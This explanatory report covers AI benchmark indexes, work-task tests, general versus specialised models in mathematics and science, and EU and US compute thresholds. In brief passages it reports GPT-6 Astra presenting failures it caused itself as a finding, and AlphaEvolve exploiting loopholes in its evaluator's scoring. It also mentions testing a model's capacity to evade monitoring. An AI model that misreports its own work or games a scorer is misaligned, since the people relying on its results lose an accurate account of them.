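Epoch AI publishes both a general index and a test of real work, so readers can see how far a high index score translates into finished work. Its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

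Indexes for particular fields show some of what the combined number leaves out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the overall lead with 166 points, to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. But it scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable's 167, so a programmer who chose by the overall score would have picked the weaker model for the job.

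In an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October version of the work test, in which six models tried 11 tasks from Epoch's own work. The tasks included designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt, without human help.

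The score is the percentage of requirements that a model's work met, out of those Epoch would apply to an employee. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. If a person had submitted this work, Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for changes.

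In November, Hong reported results for six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index did not meet the standard for employees.

A model can also rank first overall on a test of work tasks and still be weak in one field. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where the firm expects advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering.

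A single index is most useful when the gap between models is large. Fable 5.2 would probably beat GPT-4 at nearly any task, and the general factor in benchmark scores is a good reason to expect this without testing every task. Among the top models, differences in particular abilities can easily outweigh a small difference in the overall score.

Even a large lead doesn't show that a model can finish a job, because one weak ability may be enough to spoil the result. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra planned and ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output length limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Astra had the technical skill to run the experiment, but it didn't identify its own mistake as the cause of the failures.

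A model can also do one task well and fail at a closely related one. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and the group now partly automates that step. When Hong and colleagues gave the same model many examples and asked it for a graphic in Epoch's style, the result was unclear because it contained too much information. They had to try both tasks to learn which one they could hand over.

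## Whether scientific work needs a specialised system

Scientists who want to hand work to AI can often choose between a general-purpose model and one trained for their field. Mathematics offers the clearest comparison, because both kinds of system have attempted the same contest and a computer can check a proof.

### From silver to gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024 two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

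AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaProof treats a proof like a game. Lean displays what remains to be proved, AlphaProof suggests a move, and Lean accepts the move only if it is valid. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, AlphaProof could first write the numbers as 2m and 2n. It would then have to show that 2m + 2n is twice a whole number, and rewriting the sum as 2(m + n) would finish the proof.

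DeepMind trained AlphaProof in roughly this way:

1. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Because it produced many versions of each, this gave about 80 million formal statements.
2. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, using a learning method from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go.
3. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, training made the moves in it more likely in future.
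4. When AlphaProof met a very hard contest problem, it generated many variations of that problem and trained on those too.

AlphaGeometry 2 handles only geometry. Its language model suggests points or lines to add to the diagram, and a program with built-in geometric rules works out what follows.

Both systems needed people to translate the contest problems into formal language. AlphaProof spent up to three days on some problems, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

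At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an advanced version of Gemini called Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both were general reasoning models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English within the students' time limit. Deep Think explores several approaches at once. Neither model used a proof checker such as Lean to rule out invalid steps, so people had to grade the proofs.

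Calling these systems "general" needs some qualification. DeepMind had given Deep Think extra training on theorem-proving, along with a collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems. OpenAI attributed its result to general methods rather than olympiad-specific ones.

Specialised systems had also improved. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which works in Lean, scored 30 points on the 2025 problems. Harmonic's Aristotle, which also produces Lean proofs, solved five of the six, as many as the general models. So by 2025 both general and specialised systems could earn a gold medal.

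### How AlphaEvolve combines the two approaches

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in May 2025, is a hybrid. It uses general-purpose language models to write programs and an automatic evaluator to decide which programs are good:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs any version of the program and gives it a score.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt, along with their scores.
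3. Language models propose changes. In the original version, a fast Gemini model supplied many ideas and a stronger, slower one supplied fewer but better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them. It can start with cheap tests, to avoid wasting time on programs that obviously fail.
5. The best programs go into the database, along with some that are promising in different ways, and the cycle repeats.

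The variety matters because the best program so far may be a dead end, while a slightly worse one might contain an idea that leads to much better programs.

One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices, or tables of numbers, that needs 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The method taught in schools takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the four-by-four case with 7 × 7, or 49. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system built specifically to find such methods, found one that needs 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

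AlphaEvolve did worse when DeepMind removed the evolutionary search or used only a small language model, so its success depends on both the search and the quality of its language models. The language models suggest sensible changes to a program, whereas random edits are rarely sensible, and the evaluator rejects the many suggestions that look sensible but don't help.

The evaluator is also the main limit on what AlphaEvolve can do. A computer can count multiplications in a fraction of a second, but it can't score a theory of what causes Alzheimer's disease. Even in mathematics, the evaluator must be designed carefully. When the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, they found that it would exploit loopholes in the scoring, such as a tolerance for rounding errors.

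Waslekar counts AlphaEvolve as scientific AI. That fits its purpose, but very little of AlphaEvolve itself is specific to any one science. The specialised part is mostly the evaluator, which the user writes for each problem.

### The famous problems of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians can estimate how many primes lie below a given number, and the hypothesis implies a strict limit on the error. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

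On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes him as saying he discovered it "working with Claude". He released 17 million lines of Lean code without a conventional paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

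Claude is a general-purpose model, but it didn't work alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge, an expert, steered the work, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Lean, a specialised proof checker, then provided certainty that neither he nor Claude could.

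The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks, which took volunteers about a day:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
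4. The proof is valid. Several separate proof checkers accepted it, including two that come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one.

These checks did not require anyone to follow the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, mentions that on the same day another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by hand rather than in Lean. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

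It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to Claude. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theory blog, Persiflage (2026) says that Alpöge has perhaps been better than any other individual at getting AI to prove new theorems. Persiflage suggests that Alpöge's skill and his access to better models and more computing power both contributed, but doesn't estimate how much each mattered.

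Earlier results suggest that the model mattered a lot. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis but had found a related result in the attempt.

The Jacobian conjecture is about rules that move points using only addition and multiplication. One such rule sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). It never changes the area of a shape, and another rule of the same kind, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y), undoes it. The conjecture was that whenever a rule multiplies all areas (or volumes, in higher dimensions) by the same non-zero factor, another rule of this kind will undo it. A single counterexample is enough to disprove this, and a counterexample is much easier to check than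 a long proof.

Alpöge also worked with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and in August they proved that solutions can break down. Scientific American reports that they built on an approach by two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and checked the proof in Lean. According to Willison, they had worked on the problem for almost a year and made extensive use of Claude and of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither Claude nor Codex was built specifically for mathematics.

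Two other results are harder to classify. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a certain logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. An unreleased model could be general or trained mainly for mathematics, and a correct proof isn't enough to tell which. Anthropic's own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came from an internal Claude model, so it more likely came from a general-purpose system.

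The amount of human guidance also varied widely. Torres reports the contrast Konstantin Kakaes draws in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* between Alpöge's months of repeated work with Claude and the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

Mathematics may be unusually favourable to general models because developers and users can check whether a proof works with the proof assistant Lean, however strange the argument. A chemist who asks a model what a blurry gel image implies has no comparable way to check the answer.

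### Language models trained for science

Some developers train a general language model further on scientific papers, textbooks or exam questions, while others train a model on scientific text from the start. In most recent comparisons, the resulting models have not beaten general models at science.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Working scientists and PhD candidates wrote the questions from published papers and their own experiments. Most of the questions require reading an image, such as a spectrum or a microscope picture. The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%, compared with 25.0% for the four science-specialised models. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, and the best specialised one, Intern-S2 Preview-397B, scored 29.0%.

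The gap doesn't prove that specialising made the models worse. All four specialised models belong to one family, Intern-S, while the general group includes the most expensive models from the largest AI companies. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of specialisation from differences in size and training. They work at Alibaba, whose general-purpose Qwen models were in the test, though other companies' scores are enough to show the gap.

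The mistakes help explain why training on more scientific text might not be enough. In the typical model, about a third of errors came from failing to read an image precisely. Knowing more organic chemistry won't help a model that reads a peak on a graph in the wrong place. Another fifth or so came from relying on familiar patterns over the evidence in the image, and extra training on textbooks could make this problem worse.

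Han and colleagues retested eleven models with general-purpose tools, giving all of them web search and most of them the ability to run code. All eleven improved, one of them from 36.6% to 45.5%, but the best score rose only to 56.1%. In many cases where tools fixed an answer, the model had written code to measure something in the image.

*SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025) found an even more one-sided result, with three general models doing better overall than four science-specialised ones on truthfulness, resistance to misleading inputs, safety and research ethics. But the two groups were badly matched. One specialised model, Darwin 1.5, was built on LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023. Another, FORGE-L, was trained on 257 billion tokens, while one of the general models, Llama 4 Scout, was trained on about 40 trillion, more than 150 times as many. A comparison like this can help a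 laboratory choose between existing models, but it is weak evidence about whether specialised training works.

Astronomy provides a better-matched comparison. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 204 text-only questions from the American astronomy olympiad. A GPT-5 judge gave each answer 1 point if correct, half a point if partly correct and none if wrong.

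| Model | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | General | 0.65 |
| AstroSage 70B | Astronomy | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | General | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | General | 0.26 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | General | 0.12 |
| AstroSage 8B | Astronomy | 0.10 |

The number in most of the names is the model's size in billions of parameters. AstroSage 70B beat a general model of the same size by 0.07, so its training in astronomy may well have helped, although a difference that small could be partly due to chance. The gap between AstroSage and GPT-5.5 was about five times as large. GPT-OSS 20B, a general model less than a third of AstroSage's size, scored about the same as AstroSage when GPT-5 was the judge and clearly higher when Claude was.

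Some of AstroSage's developers helped write this study, so they had little reason to make AstroSage look bad. In 2025, AstroSage 70B had led general models on a multiple-choice astronomy test. That kind of test measures knowledge of astronomy facts, while olympiad problems also require long calculations, and newer general models have become much better at these.

Comparing a model with the one it was made from is the best way to isolate the effect of specialised training. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) did this for four families of science-tuned models in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*. They asked each model to write a paragraph on each of 2,500 concepts, from engineering to philosophy, and then to list references for it.

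In every pair, the science-tuned model did worse at references. The score combines two fractions: the share of a model's references that exist, and the number of real references divided by five, capped at 1. If a model lists ten references and four exist, the fractions are 0.4 and 0.8, and the score is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8), or 0.53. Tulu 2, a general model with 70 billion parameters, averaged 0.300, while its science-tuned version, SciTulu, averaged 0.177.

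The results for factual accuracy were mixed. Tulu 2 and SciTulu were almost equally accurate. OpenScholar did better than its general counterpart when the testers checked claims against web pages, but worse when they used survey papers. Overall, the science-tuned models were less reliable and worded their claims more confidently.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues therefore rule out the explanation that science-tuned models do worse only because they start from weaker models. But they used small or fairly old models, and their automatic fact-checks showed only modest agreement with human experts' judgments. The results are strong evidence that some common ways of training a model on scientific papers make it worse at citing them, but much weaker evidence that specialised training can't work.

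### When specialised training pays

*Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026) reviews language models that reason step by step in 28 scientific disciplines and comes to almost the opposite conclusion. In the studies it discusses, small specialised models often beat much larger general ones. One example, RetroDFM-R, works backwards from a molecule to ingredients that a chemist could make it from. Another, Fin-R1, does financial reasoning.

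There are three arguments for using a specialised system in scientific work. A specialised model doesn't have to use its limited capacity on casual conversation or dozens of languages. Developers can train it against definite answers, such as those in a database of known chemical reactions. The rules of its field also narrow the possible steps towards an answer.

The second reason is probably the strongest, because AlphaProof also improved by getting a reliable signal from Lean. The first matters more for small models. A model with 7 billion parameters may have to give up some knowledge of poetry to learn more chemistry, but the largest models have room for a lot of both. General models can also learn from definite answers, and their developers now widely train them this way.

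Part of the disagreement may come from who runs the tests. Researchers who present a new specialised model usually test it on the task they built it for, and they are less likely to publish if it loses. Broad benchmarks such as the one by Han and colleagues test skills that a specialised model's developers may not have had in mind. AstroSage 70B, which Ferdinan and colleagues also list as an example of a specialised model, shows how quickly such a model can lose its advantage when better general models arrive.

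Specialised training did help in a large study of scientific judgement. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited scientists with recent preprints to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from questions in the scientists' own papers. The scientists rated each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Of the 6,749 who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

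Bao and colleagues first checked whether general models could predict the ratings. They mostly couldn't, because they gave nearly every hypothesis a score a little above the middle of the scale, while scientists rated weak ideas harshly. The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small general model, on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently.

The model learns to give each hypothesis a score, s. The probability that a scientist prefers hypothesis A to hypothesis B is then:

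P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 69% if A's score is higher by 0.8. Training adjusts the scores so that the hypotheses scientists preferred score higher, with a larger gap where the ratings were further apart.

The version for biology picked the hypothesis that scientists considered more novel 69% of the time. The best existing model trained to predict human preferences did so 49% of the time, about the same as chance. For comparison, independent reviewers of conference papers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, although they were judging whole papers rather than hypotheses.

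In a study of preprints, training models on scientists' ratings helped more than specialising them by field. Models trained on one field slightly outperformed a single model trained on all fields, but only where the field had plenty of ratings. Biology made up 68% of the preprints and chemistry only 3%, so a chemistry model would have had far fewer examples to learn from.

This success is limited. These models judge hypotheses but don't invent them, and they learn which hypotheses scientists currently like, and those may not turn out to be true. The scientists also knew that AI had written the hypotheses. But the study fits a pattern in which specialised training works best when it supplies something general models lack. General models are already trained on a lot of scientific text, but the 25,139 sets of expert ratings were new.

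### Models that predict structures and weather

AlphaFold and the best AI weather models are more specialised than AstroSage because they don't process ordinary text. AlphaFold outputs the positions of atoms. GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model, takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago at about a million points around the world, and predicts its state six hours from now. It then uses that prediction to make the next one. Forty such steps give a ten-day forecast in about a minute.

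The natural comparison for these models is with other specialised methods. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, DeepMind reported that GraphCast was more accurate than the European weather centre's main physics simulation on about 90% of the quantities tested. A benchmark of scientific questions can't show whether a language model could forecast as accurately, because explaining why a storm formed is very different from calculating the wind speed at a million points.

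Some evidence suggests that learning from text adds little to numerical prediction. In 2024 Mingtian Tan and colleagues tested three methods that use language models to forecast data such as electricity use and weather readings. When they removed the language model or replaced it with a much simpler component, the forecasts were usually as good or better. Those language models were older and smaller than today's, and a 2026 model could also write and run its own forecasting program. But it would then be building a specialised system, and training one as good as GraphCast would take decades of weather records and a lot of computing power.

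General models are more useful for deciding which specialised model to use and what to do with the result. In the Virtual Lab, which a team at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub described in *Nature* in 2025, several agents based on GPT-4o took on roles such as immunologist and computational biologist. A human researcher gave them the goal of designing nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins, that would attach to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The agents decided to modify four known nanobodies and wrote a program that used three specialised tools:

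1. ESM, a language model for protein sequences, suggested promising changes.
2. A version of AlphaFold predicted how each changed nanobody would fit against the virus's spike protein.
3. Rosetta, a physics-based program, estimated how tightly they would hold together.

This produced 92 designs. People made and tested them in a laboratory, and two showed improved binding to recent variants while still attaching to the original virus.

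The combined system needed both models, because GPT-4o couldn't have predicted the structures accurately and AlphaFold couldn't have decided which proteins were worth trying. Like a language model that runs Stockfish, the system can do things that its general model hasn't learned to do. A better general model might choose better designs or need less help from people, but it would probably still use a specialised model like AlphaFold.

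### Evo 2, a broad model within one science

Specialised models can also be broad within their field. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, works much like a language model but processes DNA instead of text. Its developers trained it to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence (A, C, G or T), using about 9 trillion letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and can take in a million letters at once.

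Cells use DNA to make RNA and proteins, so a model that has learned which DNA sequences occur in nature has also learned something about both. Without being told which mutations cause disease, Evo 2 can estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful by comparing two probabilities:

score = log P(mutated sequence) − log P(original sequence)

If the model gives the usual letter at some position a probability of 0.90 and the mutated letter 0.01, that position alone contributes ln(0.01 / 0.90), or about −4.5, to the score. A strongly negative score means such sequences have rarely survived evolution, often because they harm the organism. In tests on BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations greatly increase the risk of breast cancer, the Arc Institute reported that the model separated harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones with over 90% accuracy.

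The same model can identify parts of genes, score mutations outside genes and write new DNA sequences. In September 2025 researchers announced that they had used Evo models, further trained on related viruses, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked.

This breadth somewhat reduces performance. AlphaMissense, a DeepMind model built only to score changes to single amino acids in proteins, did better than Evo 2 on that kind of mutation. But Evo 2 can also score mutations that insert or delete several DNA letters, which AlphaMissense can't, so a geneticist who studies many kinds of mutation may prefer Evo 2.

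Evo 2 works only within biology, much as a chess engine works only on chess. It can't read a question in English, explain its score to a patient or add two numbers. It probably fits best at Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's second level of generality, mastery of a set of related tasks. On Morris and colleagues' grid it would be narrow, in the same column as AlphaFold, even though Evo 2 can do many more things than AlphaFold.

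Developers have started to connect specialised models to general ones more closely than by having an agent call them as tools. BioReason, which Ferdinan and colleagues also discuss, passes the internal output of a DNA model such as Evo 2 directly to a language model, which then reasons in English about which biological process a mutation disrupts. BioReason's developers found that the combination did better than either a DNA model or a language model alone.

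## How laws separate general-purpose models from narrow ones

Researchers can describe a model's breadth by degree, calling Evo 2 broader than AlphaFold and narrower than a chatbot, but a law needs a cutoff because a developer either has legal duties for a model or doesn't. The European Union's AI Act and a 2023 American executive order both based their cutoffs partly on the amount of computation used to train a model.

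### The European definition

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines general-purpose AI models in Article 3(63). *General-purpose AI models*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the full definition. Such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

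Because of this exclusion, the legal category depends on whether a model has been released as well as on what it can do. Even a model that can do many different things may fall outside the category until it is released.

The definition doesn't specify how many tasks make a "wide range" or how well a model must do them. The number of tasks counted depends on the level of performance required, as the invented System B showed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that even the official guidance still doesn't define "significant generality".

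Developers need to know whether their model counts as general-purpose because the EU AI Act requires anyone who supplies such a model to document it and have a copyright policy. If the model also poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), these rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

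### What training compute measures

In July 2025 the Commission published a more practical test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language (as text or speech), or produce images or video from text.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers carry out to train a model. For a typical language model, a common estimate is:

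training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It then does about twice as much work to calculate how each parameter should change, for a total of about six operations per parameter.

A model with a billion parameters would reach 10²³ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A chip doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about eight years to do this, and a thousand such chips would take about three days.

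The Commission chose 10²³ operations because developers typically use about that many to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* traces the billion-parameter figure to a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) that treats it as a sign of generality. But a model can have more than a billion parameters and still fall below 10²³. Training one with 4 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²² operations.

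The Commission used judgement in setting the exact threshold. Its draft had put the figure at 10²² operations, according to Freshfields. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's experts looked at eight reference models, which had used between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations, so the final threshold falls within their range. It is also low by the standards of the largest developers. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that by July 2025 Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be.

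The second half of the test is about output because, according to *Recital 99* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, large generative models can produce content flexibly enough to suit many different tasks. This reasoning is most convincing for language, since people can both describe almost any mental task and receive the answer in words.

### Models above the figure that are still narrow

Compute and output together are only an indication that a model is general-purpose. The guidelines give examples of models that meet both conditions and still don't qualify. A model trained only to transcribe speech generates text, and its developer may have used more than 10²³ operations to train it, but it does one narrow task. Another example is a model that only reads text aloud.

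Freshfields and Paul, Weiss both mention a model that only increases the resolution of images. It is narrow for the same reason, though it arguably also fails the output condition, since it starts from an image rather than text. A weather model more clearly fails the output condition, however much computation its training took, because its output is numbers such as temperatures and wind speeds.

Conversely, Freshfields notes that a model below 10²³ operations can still be general-purpose if it shows enough generality and competence. This exception matters more as developers learn to train capable models with less computation. It could also matter for robotics, where a model might control a machine in hundreds of different jobs without generating language.

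These examples are easy to classify because everyone agrees that transcription is one task. But suppose a speech model transcribes 50 languages, translates between them, and writes minutes of meetings. A developer could call this one task, processing speech, much as IBM called ChatGPT's work a single task. A regulator could count three tasks, or well over a thousand if each pair of languages counts separately. The compute figure doesn't determine how to count tasks, so the classification of such models still depends on the undefined phrase in the Act.

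The 2025 test appears to still be in use. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the Commission's guidelines up to July 2026, and none of the newer ones, which cover high-risk systems and transparency, replaces the guidelines on general-purpose models.

### The American figures and biological models

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) instead used compute to decide which powerful models companies had to report to the government. Companies had to describe how they protected these models and how the models did in safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

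The figure is probably lower because a narrow scientific model can pose a serious risk at a much smaller scale. A biological model is trained only on sequences, so it may become good enough to help someone design a dangerous virus long before its training compute approaches that of a leading chatbot. If the government had used 10²⁶ for both, it would probably have learned about chatbots but missed the biological models.

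Europe uses the 10²³ threshold to help identify broad models, whereas the United States used the same number to identify narrow models that were possibly dangerous.

| Model | Training compute | Output | EU test | US order of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | About 8 × 10²³ | Text | General-purpose | No report required |
| Invented speech transcriber | 10²⁴ | Text | Meets both conditions, but too narrow | No report required |
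| Invented weather model | 10²⁴ | Weather data | Not general-purpose | No report required |
| Evo 2 | About 2 × 10²⁴ | DNA sequences | Fails the output condition | Above the biological figure |
| Invented large language model | 2 × 10²⁶ | Text | General-purpose | Above the general figure |

The compute figures for Qwen and Evo 2 come from the formula above. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *White House aims for AI action plan within 6 months*, so Evo 2, which came out later, would not have had to comply.

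Even for biological models, compute is a rough guide to danger because the risk also depends on the training data. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data. A much smaller model trained mainly on those viruses could pose a greater risk while staying below the threshold of 10²³ operations.

The order focused on "dual-use foundation models", which it defined partly by broad training data and usefulness in a wide range of contexts. Biological models, such as one trained only on DNA, fit that definition badly. The order's separate figure for them implied that a model can be risky without being broad.

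The order is no longer in force, but California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, uses its general threshold and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law after vetoing a broader bill.

### Powerful models below 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published figures that make a threshold of 10²⁶ operations look much less useful. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid improvements in algorithms and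 considers compute an insufficient indicator of what a model can do.

The word "most" allows for exceptions. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. If so, a 10²⁶ rule would still cover the strongest Claude models, but it would miss many others that are far more capable than anything available when Biden signed the order.

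Nesov also guesses that training methods new in 2026 improve a model about as much as tripling its training compute would. If so, a developer could now use 10²⁶ operations to match a model that once took 3 × 10²⁶. Another such improvement would cut that to about 3 × 10²⁵. The model would be just as capable and dangerous, but a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover it.

The problem affects legal tests of capability much more than tests of breadth. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is below the American threshold of 10²⁶, but it is 500 times above the European threshold for general-purpose models and five times above the European threshold for systemic risk. Kaplan's statement therefore gives little reason to think that many Claude models fall outside the European rules, but it does suggest that nobody should use the American threshold to decide which models are powerful.

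A model's capability depends on how it is trained as well as how much. Radar Digital reports Kaplan's comparison of three older models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training, was almost the same, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The later gains came from reinforcement learning. The comparison shows how much models with similar pretraining can differ. It is stronger evidence against judging models by their pretraining loss than against counting total compute, since reinforcement learning uses compute too.

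### Why regulators might keep counting compute

Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take. If a company plans to run 25,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, the total will be about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A regulator could check this figure against the company's purchases of chips and electricity, and ask about safeguards while there is still time to change the plan.

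Test results come later than compute figures and are easier to dispute, because they depend on how testers set up the model, as with the Remote Labor Index. A law that applied only to models with high scores would also require someone to test every model first, including thousands that pose no serious risk. Compute is an easy way to decide which models are worth testing.

A training-compute threshold for deciding which models to test has to miss few dangerous models without covering an unmanageable number of harmless ones, but it doesn't have to measure capability well. Setting it too low leads to some unnecessary testing, which is usually a smaller mistake than missing a model that can help build a weapon. By late 2026, a general threshold of 10²⁶ operations is probably too high. Regulators could lower it, but if algorithms keep improving, they would have to keep lowering it, and each reduction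 would cover more small companies and university laboratories.

That would also make enforcement harder. backslashN raises this concern about proposed international agreements that would rely on monitoring large groups of chips. A dangerous model that needs fewer chips is easier to train somewhere unmonitored.

Kaplan was responding to a different proposal, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not go past each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, a cap on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Anthropic would rather test the finished model's abilities and its capacity to evade monitoring, measure how much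 of AI development is done by AI, and also have outside evaluators who can see inside the laboratories.

These measurements are closer to what regulators want to know, but most can only be made once a model exists. It probably makes sense for regulators to use compute to decide which models to examine, and tests to decide what to do about them. The European guidelines come closer to this than a fixed number does, because the Commission can include a model below its compute figure or exclude one above it. That flexibility leaves companies less certain whether the law applies to them.

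### When everything is "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 the American government adopted vocabulary that removes these distinctions. On the 29th, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in official letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

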